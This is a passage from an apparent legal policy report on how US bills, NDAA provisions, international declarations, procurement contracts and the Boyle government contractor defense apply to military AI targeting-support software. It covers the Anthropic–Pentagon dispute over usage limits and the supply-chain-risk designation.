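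The senators introduced most of the bills shortly before a Senate committee wrote its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy law. Congress has used the NDAA to address AI before. For example, LawAI notes that the 2026 act created a steering committee of senior officials to make policy on advanced AI.

### The Senate bills

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* on June 8. It covers autonomous weapons and any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops or fields. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for research and engineering would have to verify that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review. A second verification before fielding would require an updated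 legal review and a plan for monitoring changes in the tool's data, surroundings and use.

This would apparently give the example tool the legal review that American rules do not now require. However, the bill's exceptions include "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that this exempts Maven. The opposing argument is that the exceptions list only categories of autonomous weapon systems, so AI capabilities are not exempt. That reading is better, because otherwise the bill's many references to AI capabilities would have little effect, but the drafters should have made it explicit.

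The bill would also have lawyers keep using the Pentagon's current legal test for weapons, which the example tool would pass. The tool's wrong flags on the quiet road would matter mainly for the under secretary's check on risks to non-targets.

Each verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". A tool with weekly updates would go through about 156 versions in that time. The Pentagon's testing office would have to make sure that changes did not degrade critical safety features, so engineers might notice a rising false alarm rate. But the bill would not clearly require lawyers to review the tool again. The under secretary could also waive the updated legal review, even for more than a year, if the Pentagon deployed the tool in response to a real conflict.

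Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* would require weapons and AI capabilities to record, as far as practicable, target data, the system's decision logic and operators' actions in enough detail for a review after an attack. Such records might show whether Maven proposed the school in Minab as a target or only displayed it. The bill does not require a legal review of software, and its stricter duties, including adversarial testing and retesting after significant updates, apply only to weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision.

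Kelly's bill would also create an incident repository, modeled on the systems airlines use to learn from near misses. Staff would report cases in which an AI capability selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked. If the example tool's analysts approved 8% of the wrong flags on the quiet road, they would catch about 455 a day and miss about 40. The repository would therefore mostly contain errors that people caught, and the missed errors would appear only if someone investigated the strikes.

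Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* is the broadest of the Senate bills. The text her office published lists intelligence support to lethal targeting and decision support in time-sensitive operations among its "high-consequence" uses. Maven and the example tool both fit that description, and no one would have to decide whether either is a weapon. The bill calls for testing throughout a system's life, audit records, and extra human review of uncertain or anomalous results. Its weakness is that the defense secretary designates the high-consequence uses. The listed examples suggest that the secretary would have to include targeting support, but the wording is somewhat ambiguous.

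Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* covers systems that use AI to generate, prioritize or recommend targets, but only if they are autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon systems. Maven's status would therefore be as doubtful under the Act as it is under Directive 3000.09. The Act's testing rule is the best of the group. Just Security reports that it requires tests in settings with a realistic civilian presence. Such tests would show how much less reliable the example tool's flags are on the quiet road than near the front. A test on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles would hide this, because only about 1% of the flags would be wrong.

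Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* would not apply to the example tool. According to her office, the bill requires human authorization of lethal strikes by autonomous weapons, bars the use of AI to spy on Americans, and keeps the decision to launch nuclear weapons with people. The defense secretary could waive the limit on autonomous weapons in extraordinary circumstances if the system's error rate was no higher than that of trained operators. Maven, which was less accurate than human analysts in its early tests, would not have to meet that error-rate condition because a person orders each strike.

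Proposals to regulate advisory software predate these bills. The *AWARE Act*, which Senator Peter Welch's office described in 2024, covered AI-enabled targeting and "related decision support systems".

### The defense authorization bills

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 NDAA, Senate Bill 4784, on June 10. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains that the draft's AI rules largely track the Coons–Reed bill and include substantial parts of Kelly's. The committee's Republican majority accepted these rules, so they have support from both parties.

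According to Just Security, section 1647 covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. It requires reviews before development and fielding, an updated legal review, realistic testing, and training for operators to question and override the software. It also adopts Slotkin's prohibitions without her waiver. The Pentagon's testing office would handle much of the enforcement, but Liang points out that the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. If Congress agrees, the office will have to test more systems with far fewer people.

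The House version is less detailed but covers decision support more clearly. Section 1524, which Representative Sara Jacobs proposed, would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" operational decisions about the use of force. The new policy would have to address human responsibility, audit trails, testing and training. Just Security does not list legal review among the policy's required contents, and Liang considers the House text more deferential to the Pentagon.

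The Senate text requires a legal review but may carry over the exception for systems that are not weapons. The House text clearly covers those systems but apparently leaves legal review to the Pentagon. A compromise that combined the House's scope with the Senate's duties would require a legal review of Maven.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Would it cover the example tool? | Main check on the Pentagon | Progress |
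|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons, Reed | Probably | Two verifications, annual report to Congress | Introduced June 8; largely copied into the Senate NDAA |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Yes, for design and records, but not certification | Regular reports and briefings to Congress | Introduced June 4; partly copied into the Senate NDAA |
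| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Yes, if the secretary designates its use | Audits, notice to Congress | Introduced June 2 |
| HALO Act | Schiff | Only as part of a weapon system | A named commander answers for each engagement or class of engagements | Introduced by June |
| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | No | Prohibitions | Similar bans in the Senate NDAA |
| Senate NDAA, section 1647 | Armed Services Committee | Probably | Reviews and the testing office | Through committee June 10 |
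| House NDAA, section 1524 | Jacobs | Yes | The Pentagon's own revised policy | Passed by the full House |

By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the NDAA, but the Senate version had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Negotiators from both chambers normally merge the two versions, and Congress usually passes the result in December or January. The final wording was therefore still undecided, including whether any of these provisions would survive.

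Section 1634 of the Senate draft would regulate vendors directly. It would cover companies that have at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts and either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a developer that has. Palantir would probably qualify because of the language models in Maven, even if its own research spending fell below the threshold. Covered companies would have to report security practices and "materially concerning model behavior", certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate, and report acute national security risks within 72 hours.

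The section is mainly about spies and sabotage, but its definition of concerning behavior includes anything that could materially affect the performance of a Pentagon contract. That arguably covers a sudden doubling of a targeting tool's false alarm rate. The reports could later show what a vendor knew and when, although the Pentagon would protect them as classified or proprietary. A small company selling the example tool for $20 million would not have to file them.

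### What critics want, and where the Pentagon stands

*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* identifies several gaps in the bills. None systematically requires an assessment of civilian harm before deployment, and none provides for an investigation after a strike that involved AI. The bills concentrate on the final decision to use force, although software can shape a target list long before that. Their human-control provisions also set no minimum review time and do not limit how many recommendations one person may handle, so an analyst with thirty seconds for each recommendation could satisfy many of them.

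Other critics object to the wording. In the online magazine Responsible Statecraft, González calls the undefined phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Slotkin's bill a loophole that probably makes it meaningless. In the same article, Klare considers the exceptions strict but concedes that a determined Pentagon will find a way around Congress. González is right about the phrase, which the Pentagon has used for years without a clear definition. The Senate NDAA improves on it somewhat by listing what an operator must be able to do, including stopping an attack. But knowing when to refuse a flag is harder for an analyst than refusing it.

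The Pentagon's position is clearer from its orders than from any response to the bills. Liang reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In June President Trump told the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. The House text fits that approach better than the Senate's because it leaves the details to the department. According to Just Security, the military also tends to resist limits on the pace or scale of its operations. Speed can matter greatly to soldiers under attack, but that is a reason to review a tool before a war begins, and the Coons–Reed bill already makes generous allowance for emergencies.

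Industry has less reason to object, because the main Senate provisions put the burden on the Pentagon. The bill also declares a policy of using AI as much as practicable, which is good for sales. Large contractors could reasonably complain that section 1634 makes them report on models that other companies own and may not want to explain. Kelly's bill does not address compensation for injured people or vendor liability, so a family harmed by a targeting error would still depend on ordinary tort law.

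### International commitments without binding force

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States issued in its present form in November 2023, calls for states to take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to keep their military AI within international law. More than fifty states have endorsed it. The declaration covers military AI in general, whether or not a system counts as a means of warfare. But it is not legally binding, and "such as" lets a government choose a step other than legal review.

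Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced nonbinding texts. At Seoul in September 2024, about sixty countries, including the United States, endorsed the *Blueprint for Action*, which encourages states to develop effective legal review procedures. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text. The United States did not endorse it, and neither did China.

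UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, affirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle, including design and development. It also asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and Australia's statement about its own reviews was one of the replies. A further resolution in 2025 arranged informal exchanges for 2026, which *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes as a new forum. The resolutions are recommendations, so they do not oblige any state to conduct a review.

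Separate talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 the participating states agreed on a set of non-binding principles, one of which repeats the test in Article 36 almost word for word, including the undefined word "means". Under this principle, states must determine whether a new weapon, means or method would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". The United States and Israel joined the consensus although neither is a party to the Protocol. The principle applies only "in accordance with States' obligations under international law", so it adds no duty to those a state already has.

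### Three options for decision support

Blanchard and Bruun, the SIPRI researchers, set out three diplomatic options for targeting software. States could explicitly include it in their work on autonomous weapons, create a separate process for it, or take no specific approach.

Adding decision support software to the talks on autonomous weapons would save time, because diplomats in Geneva have discussed for more than a decade how far the law lets people rely on machines. They agree that responsibility stays with humans, and their ideas about audit trails and chains of command would apply to the example tool with little change. Joint talks would also make it harder for an army to avoid the rules on autonomous weapons by adding an analyst who approves everything. But the Geneva group works by consensus, so one state can block agreement, and a new subject would give it another reason to do so.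 The talks also concern the moment when a weapon strikes, whereas software like Lavender may put a person on a list weeks earlier. States that deny that such software is a weapon could object to discussing it there.

A separate process could concentrate on problems that are less prominent in the weapons debate. Blanchard and Bruun ask, for example, whether relying on probabilistic advice weakens the case-by-case judgment that the duty of precautions requires. The process could also address human rights law, since these tools often depend on mass surveillance. But governments would have to pay for another round of meetings, which is hard on small foreign ministries, and the countries that use the software most might stay away. Separate rules would also require a clear distinction between advice and autonomy. The Patriot missile system switches from one to the other when its crew changes the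 mode, and a state could describe a system as whichever kind had the weaker rules.

Adopting no rules specific to decision support would take the least effort and avoid an argument over definitions. The law of armed conflict already applies to every attack, and the General Assembly's discussions cover military AI of all kinds. But no one would have to settle whether Article 36 applies to software that only advises, and national practice would stay as uneven as it is now, even with texts that encourage legal reviews.

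Blanchard and Bruun think the evidence could justify any of the three, and that the choice will depend on political and institutional will. They recommend that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed, borrow what they can from the weapons debate, and commission research on the gaps. A separate process looks unpromising after A Coruña. Without taking on the whole subject, the Geneva group could still usefully agree on when an operator's approval is too cursory to count as human intervention. That would bring the worst uses of decision support under whatever rules the group eventually adopts for autonomous weapons.

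## Anthropic, the Pentagon and the law of procurement contracts

Unless Congress enacts one of these bills, the most specific limits on how the Pentagon uses a company's AI will be in their contracts. In 2026 Anthropic insisted on two such limits, refusing to let the military use its Claude language models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk.

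### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis but always prohibited the two disputed uses. The Pentagon did not at first treat those prohibitions as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

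That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow "any lawful use".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

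The Pentagon's main argument was about who decides how the military uses a vendor's technology. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, later declared that its leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time to ask for an exception. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of technology that a mission depends on.

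The objection to real-time exceptions is good, because a unit under attack cannot wait for a company to approve one. It is weaker against the policy itself. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, so it had no practical veto. For the same reason, it could not have stopped or even noticed a forbidden use.

Neither prohibition covered ordinary decision support, so Claude could work inside Maven. A similar policy would allow the example tool because an analyst must approve each flag. The policy would be an issue only if someone argued that an analyst who never rejects a flag makes the system autonomous.

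### The designation and the lawsuits

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from doing any business with the company.

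The formal determination followed on March 3. It relied on a four-page memo, dated the day before, in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The Pentagon acted under two procurement laws, section 3252 of the military code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Lin heard the challenge to the designation under section 3252, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the challenge to the designation under the 2018 act.

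Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that suspended the president's and Hegseth's directives and the section 3252 designation. She wrote that if the Pentagon worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026). Her order did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The Pentagon's technology chief maintained that the ban still stood, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. The order did not affect the designation under the 2018 Act, and on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that designation. The court compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing the supply of vital AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

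On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for public criticism, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that this means covert acts, not an open refusal of contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had not seriously considered milder measures, and that Michael's memo could not replace the risk assessment that the Pentagon's rules require from its intelligence under secretary. The day after the formal determination, Michael had emailed Anthropic that a deal was "very close".

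By then the government no longer argued that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use. It argued that the company might supply a poisoned new version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to deploy it.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a risk covered by the 2018 Act. The judges' questions in May had suggested this outcome. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, calling the model "still unpredictable". That concern is reasonable, but it applies to every large language model. In Lin's court the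 government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than similar models.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in late November.

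The exclusion under the 2018 Act stands for now, but the much wider ban on any business between Anthropic and military contractors does not. The government conceded that no statute authorized that ban. In March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, which would have been early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has ended its contracts with Anthropic. The Clearinghouse writes that it canceled them, but according to Lin's August order, the government argued that it had not yet terminated them. Lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

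### What a use limit can and cannot do

Both lawsuits concern the government's power to exclude a vendor, so they will not settle how well a contract can control military AI. A contract's limit on use resembles a condition in a legal review. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic based its proposals on its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", which a reviewer also needs to know. Since American rules probably do not require a weapons review for software like Maven, a vendor's refusal may be the only time anyone puts such a judgment in writing.

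Usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it. Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude reached the Pentagon through the companies whose platforms offered the model, so Anthropic would have had to complain to one of those companies first. A company that sues the federal government for breach of contract can normally win money but not a court order to stop the breach. The standard disputes clause also requires a contractor to keep working during a dispute. A civilian harmed by a forbidden use would have to persuade a court that the parties meant the limit to benefit people like her directly, and courts rarely accept that argument about government contracts.

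Vendors also have difficulty discovering breaches. The Pentagon's version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. The Pentagon could check for forbidden uses itself, or the parties could give the logs to an independent auditor. Unless the contract requires such a check, the vendor must rely on the customer's honesty.

| | Vendor's use limit | "Any lawful use" | Legal review with conditions |
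|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is allowed | Vendor and buyer together | The buyer, by interpreting the law | The state's lawyers and commanders |
| Evidence required | None, though the vendor knows its product | None | Tests under the expected conditions |
| Who can notice a breach | The buyer, and the vendor if it has access | The buyer | The buyer's own staff |
| Likely consequence of a breach | A contract claim for money | The same, if the vendor learns of it | Discipline or a new review |
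| How long it lasts | Until the parties change or end the contract | The same | Until a new review changes it |

An "any lawful use" clause depends on someone in the government having decided, or later deciding, what is lawful, but it does not create a legal review. It is reasonable to expect that decision for a new missile, which a lawyer must review, but not for the example tool. The clause formally excludes unlawful uses from the contract, so a vendor could object if it learned of one, but it is unlikely to.

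The government can reply that courts, commanders and Congress already enforce the law, and that the public did not elect Anthropic. This is a strong reason not to let each vendor write its own rules of war, but it is less persuasive where the law has gaps. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, argue in a brief attached to their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that present surveillance law is inadequate. Pentagon policy does not reliably fill the gap, since the department can rewrite a directive while the contract stays the same.

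Use limits also weaken when vendors compete. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A statutory duty would apply whichever company won the contract.

A better clause would allow use in targeting only after a written legal review of the version being deployed. The vendor would need only a certificate that the review took place, not its classified conclusions. This would add a check while leaving the decision with the government. Such a clause suits Claude because a deployed model is static. Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software and must train a new model to replace it, so each replacement is an obvious time for legal review.

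### How the Pentagon buys, and what records remain

How the Pentagon buys a tool largely determines which documents a reviewer or a court can later find. Federal law has favored commercial products since 1994. When the Pentagon buys one, it normally takes what is on the market, accepts the seller's usual license if that license is consistent with federal law and the Pentagon's needs, and relies on the seller's own quality checks instead of inspecting the work during production. Software can remain a commercial product after minor changes for the military.

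Buying target-finding software as a commercial product can leave the Army with little documentation. For the example tool, it might hold a license, a user manual and a brochure with the 99% figure, while the vendor kept the detailed tests. In 2018 a federal appeals court agreed with Palantir that the Army had not properly considered commercial products before planning to develop an intelligence system.

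A system built to government specifications produces many more records. The contract describes the required performance or design, and engineers record the results of tests against it. Officials sign changes and waivers, and may receive written warnings about known weaknesses. For the example tool, a specification could set a maximum false alarm rate of 1% and state the mix of traffic to use in the test. These records matter to liability because the government contractor defense depends on what the government approved and what the supplier told it.

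The Pentagon can also use an other transaction agreement, which Congress created mainly for research and prototypes. Most ordinary procurement rules do not apply, so the parties negotiate their own terms on testing, data and disputes. Anthropic described its July 2025 agreement as one of these. If the Pentagon awarded the prototype competitively and the project succeeds, it can move the project to production without a new competition, so a tool can enter daily use under documents written for an experiment.

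| Route | Records it usually leaves | Likely gap for a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial product | License, manual, warranty, market research | The vendor's internal tests and known failures |
| Built to government specifications | Specifications, test reports, approved changes, warnings | Conditions that the specifications left out |
| Other transaction agreement | Whatever the parties negotiated, often goals and milestone reports | Anything they did not think to include |

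Large systems mix these routes, so a single Maven screen may depend on a commercial license, a government-built model and a subcontract. The Pentagon also produces its own evidence, whichever route it uses. Before approving a Claude model, the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. A legal reviewer could use those results if the prompts tested for the mistakes that matter in targeting.

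### Clauses that shift the risk

Under one family of standard federal clauses, a contractor does not pay for government property that is lost or damaged after the government accepts the contractor's goods or services, even if a defect in them caused the loss. The protection ends if the contractor's managers acted with willful misconduct or a lack of good faith, and it does not cover losses that the contractor's insurance pays. The government began rewriting its procurement regulation in 2025, so the terms depend on the text of the particular contract. The older rules on these clauses excluded contracts for information technology, so a contract for targeting software may not contain one.

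Commercial contracts have a similar term, under which the seller is not liable to the government for consequential damages (further losses caused by a defect) unless an express warranty provides otherwise. The standard terms also include a warranty that the product is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract. If the contract describes the example tool's purpose as "flagging possible military vehicles for further checks", the Army will find it hard to complain that a flag alone was not enough to justify an attack.

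None of these clauses limits what an injured outsider can claim. Suppose the example tool wrongly flags a US Army truck worth $300,000, an aircraft destroys it, and the blast kills a civilian in the next car. If the contract has a limitation clause, the vendor owes the Army nothing for the truck. The clause does not affect a claim by the civilian's family, who signed no contract and lost no government property. Other defenses may still defeat their claim.

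A vendor needs an indemnity to protect itself against claims by outsiders. This is a promise by the government to cover what the vendor has to pay. Many commercial licenses require the customer to give one, but federal officials generally cannot make an open-ended promise to spend money Congress has not provided, and a standard clause makes such license terms unenforceable against the government.

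Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, lets the president authorize departments to make contracts that would facilitate the national defense without regard to some other laws. The government uses it to indemnify contractors against "unusually hazardous or nuclear risks", as the Army did in 1998 for the maker of its anthrax vaccine. The head of the department must approve the indemnity, and the contract must define the risk.

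Such an indemnity covers death, injury and property claims by outsiders, but only the part that insurance does not pay. If the family won $5 million and the vendor's insurance covered $2 million, the government would pay the other $3 million. The vendor would lose this protection if its principal officials acted in bad faith or committed willful misconduct, but not for ordinary carelessness. The government can also direct the defense of the claim, so the family might in practice be litigating against the government, which it could not sue.

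It is uncertain whether errors in targeting software would qualify for the indemnity. Lawyers could describe a mistaken strike as an unusually hazardous risk, but the contract would have to define that risk carefully, perhaps as harm from a flag that the tool raised while operating within its approved settings. The indemnity also does not automatically cover subcontractors. A model maker whose product runs on another company's platform would be covered only if the main contractor, with the contracting officer's written approval, included the same indemnity in the subcontract, so the model maker has good reason to ask about this before a war begins.

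### The data a reviewer needs

To test the example tool, a reviewer needs access to the exact version the army plans to use and permission to keep the results. The reviewer doesn't need to own the source code or the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. But finding out why the tool confuses farm trucks with military ones, or whether its training data included the test images, also requires information that perhaps only the vendor has.

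The Pentagon's rights in software depend mostly on who paid to develop it. If the government paid for all of the development of noncommercial software, the Pentagon normally gets unlimited rights to use, copy and disclose it. If both sides paid, the Pentagon usually gets rights for government purposes, which become unlimited, normally after five years. If the company paid, the government's rights are much narrower. For commercial software, the Pentagon gets the vendor's usual license and generally cannot demand technical information that the vendor does not customarily give the public, except about modifications the government paid for.

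A right to use data is also different from a right to receive it. A contract normally lists the reports and files that the company must deliver, and a test report missing from the list may stay with the vendor even though the government paid for the test. Some contracts include a clause that lets the government order data generated during the work up to three years after it accepts the last item. The government can use this clause to get a report it forgot to list, but the clause does not cover work the vendor did earlier at its own expense.

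These rules predate modern machine learning, and it is unclear whether weights, training images and records of past errors count as software or as data. The contract should therefore name each item, including, for the example tool, error rates for each type of vehicle, a description of the training data, known failures, and every change to the model or the threshold. It should also let outside testers use the material under a confidentiality agreement, because the government often cannot share data marked as proprietary without the company's consent.

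The contract should also require someone to keep retired versions of the model. If the vendor replaces its model in May and investigators examine an April strike in June, they need the April model, its settings and the original image to find out whether it would still flag the same vehicle. The vendor may prefer to delete an old model that performed badly, while the army may keep it but classify it. A claimant may not get to see the model unless a court orders disclosure and rejects any secrecy claim by the government.

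## Boyle v. United Technologies and the government contractor defense

Procurement records matter most when someone sues the vendor, because the government contractor defense depends on them. The defense comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corporation* (1988), not from a statute.

### The escape hatch

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out, and drowned. His father sued the manufacturer under state tort law, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. It opened outward, as the federal contract required, so the pressure of the water held it shut. A jury found for the father and an appeals court reversed. The Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, that federal law sometimes displaces state tort law in such cases.

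Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, first found a special federal interest in the liability of companies that carry out federal contracts. He relied on a 1940 case in which landowners along the Missouri River could not recover from a contractor whose dikes, built on government orders, had washed away part of their land. That interest alone did not displace state law, which yields only when it conflicts significantly with a federal policy.

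Scalia found the policy in the Federal Tort Claims Act. Under its discretionary-function exception, nobody can sue the government over an official's policy choices, even bad ones. Selecting a helicopter design is such a choice because officials weigh safety against cost and fighting ability, so the father could not sue the Navy over the hatch. If he could sue the builder instead, Scalia reasoned, contractors would raise their prices to cover such judgments, and the government would still pay for its choice.

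Justice William Brennan, dissenting, objected that the Federal Tort Claims Act does not protect contractors and that Congress had declined to pass bills that would have done so. He was right that the Court created the defense itself. The argument that contractors will pass the cost of lawsuits on to the government is also too broad, since it applies to a company that sells the Navy an ordinary helicopter, and the Court left that company open to suit. The stronger reason for the defense is that a jury should not overrule a design decision that officials made deliberately.

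The Court declined to base the defense on the Feres doctrine, which bars soldiers from suing the government over service injuries, because that rule would have blocked soldiers' suits even over features the government never requested and would not have covered civilians' claims. The defense therefore applies to claims by civilians too, including those whom a targeting tool wrongly flags.

### The three conditions

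To use the defense, a supplier has to prove that the United States approved reasonably precise specifications, that the equipment conformed to them, and that the supplier warned the United States about dangers it knew of and the government did not. The first two conditions ensure that an official, and not just the supplier, considered the disputed feature. Without the third, a supplier would have a reason to keep quiet about risks, since it might lose the contract by disclosing them and would face no liability for withholding them.

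According to the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026), many suits survive this test. A buyer who orders a stock helicopter by model number usually has not decided anything about its hatch, so the manufacturer generally has no defense. The same is true if the specifications do not mention the feature that caused the harm.

Scalia's other example was a contract for an air conditioner that specifies only its cooling capacity. If state law requires a certain safety feature, the manufacturer can include it and still deliver the required cooling. The two duties are different but do not conflict, so the state's rule stands. In Boyle, by contrast, the contract required the hatch design that the father said was negligent.

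### Three contracts for the example tool

Suppose an aircraft destroys a civilian car after the example tool flagged it and a hurried analyst approved the flag. The family sues the vendor in an American court, arguing that a careful company would have supplied a tool with fewer false alarms. The vendor's defense depends on how the Army bought the tool.

| Version | What the contract contains | What the vendor told the Army | Defense to this claim? |
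|---|---|---|---|
| Stock product | A product name and a price | The brochure's 99% figure | Probably not |
| Detection target | At least 90% of military vehicles detected | Test results for detection | Probably not |
| Fixed threshold | The exact alert threshold | Detection and false alarm rates at the loose and strict settings | Probably |

With the stock product, no official considered the threshold, and the contract did not prevent the vendor from shipping the tool with a stricter one. The vendor could reply that the Army knew what it was buying, but the brochure's 99% figure is weak evidence of that.

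The contract with a detection target resembles one that specifies an air conditioner's cooling capacity. But the vendor has a better argument than the air conditioner's manufacturer, because a setting that produces fewer false alarms also detects fewer military vehicles. At the strict setting the tool detects only 70% of them, so a vendor that chose that setting to protect civilians would breach the contract.

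The family would answer that a vendor can reduce false alarms without changing the threshold. If better training data had lowered the false alarm rate to 0.5% at the same 90% detection, the tool would have raised about 248 false flags a day instead of 495, and the vendor would still have met the contract. Experts would have to testify on whether that was possible. Even if it was not, the vendor could not name any official who had considered false alarms, so it would probably lose the defense.

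In the fixed-threshold case, the Army saw the test results for both settings, chose the loose one because it misses fewer military vehicles, and wrote it into the contract. A state-law duty to deliver the strict setting would conflict with that choice, as a duty to fit an inward-opening hatch did in *Boyle*. If the delivered tool performs as the tests showed, the vendor probably has the defense.

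The defense covers only the decision the Army made. If the vendor knew the tool had a high error rate on farm trucks but reported only the average, it would have failed to warn of a known danger, and a family hit in a farm truck could probably sue. If the vendor had never tested farm trucks separately, it would probably keep the defense, because courts require suppliers to warn only of dangers they actually knew about. The rule therefore discourages concealment but gives vendors little reason to look for problems unless the contract requires it.

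The Army's choice also has to be one the official was free to make. In *Berkovitz v. United States*, another 1988 decision, the Supreme Court held that the discretionary-function exception does not protect officials who break a specific mandatory rule. A claimant could argue that the vendor's defense fails for the same reason if, for example, a purchasing officer ordered the loose setting when a binding legal review had allowed only the strict one. If Congress made testing and legal review mandatory for targeting software, skipping them could also weaken the vendor's defense.

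### Courts have applied the defense to engine software

The closest precedent is *Getz v. The Boeing Co.* (2011), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In February 2007, an Army Chinook helicopter crashed in Afghanistan after an engine failed in snow and ice. The crash killed eight service members and severely injured fourteen. Army investigators suspected an electrical fault in the engine's fuel-control computer. The manufacturers' investigators thought the engine had taken in too much water and ice, and that a feature to relight it automatically might have saved the aircraft.

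The companies won on both theories. The approved specifications stated that the engine had no continuous ignition, and Army officials testified that they knew of the relighting technology and had decided against it. For the computer, the supplier had given the Army diagrams, fault-monitoring procedures and troubleshooting algorithms. Army engineers attended regular technical meetings, tested the software design and once rejected the specification until the supplier dealt with their concerns. The court contrasted this review with a "rubber stamp", which would not have been enough.

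The specification also left "actual implementations" to the designer's discretion, and the families argued that the government had therefore not made the design decisions. The court disagreed because the designer had to work within requirements the Army had approved, and the Army had scrutinized the result. It also did not matter that Britain's Royal Air Force already used a similar system, because the government must approve the design but need not have invented it.

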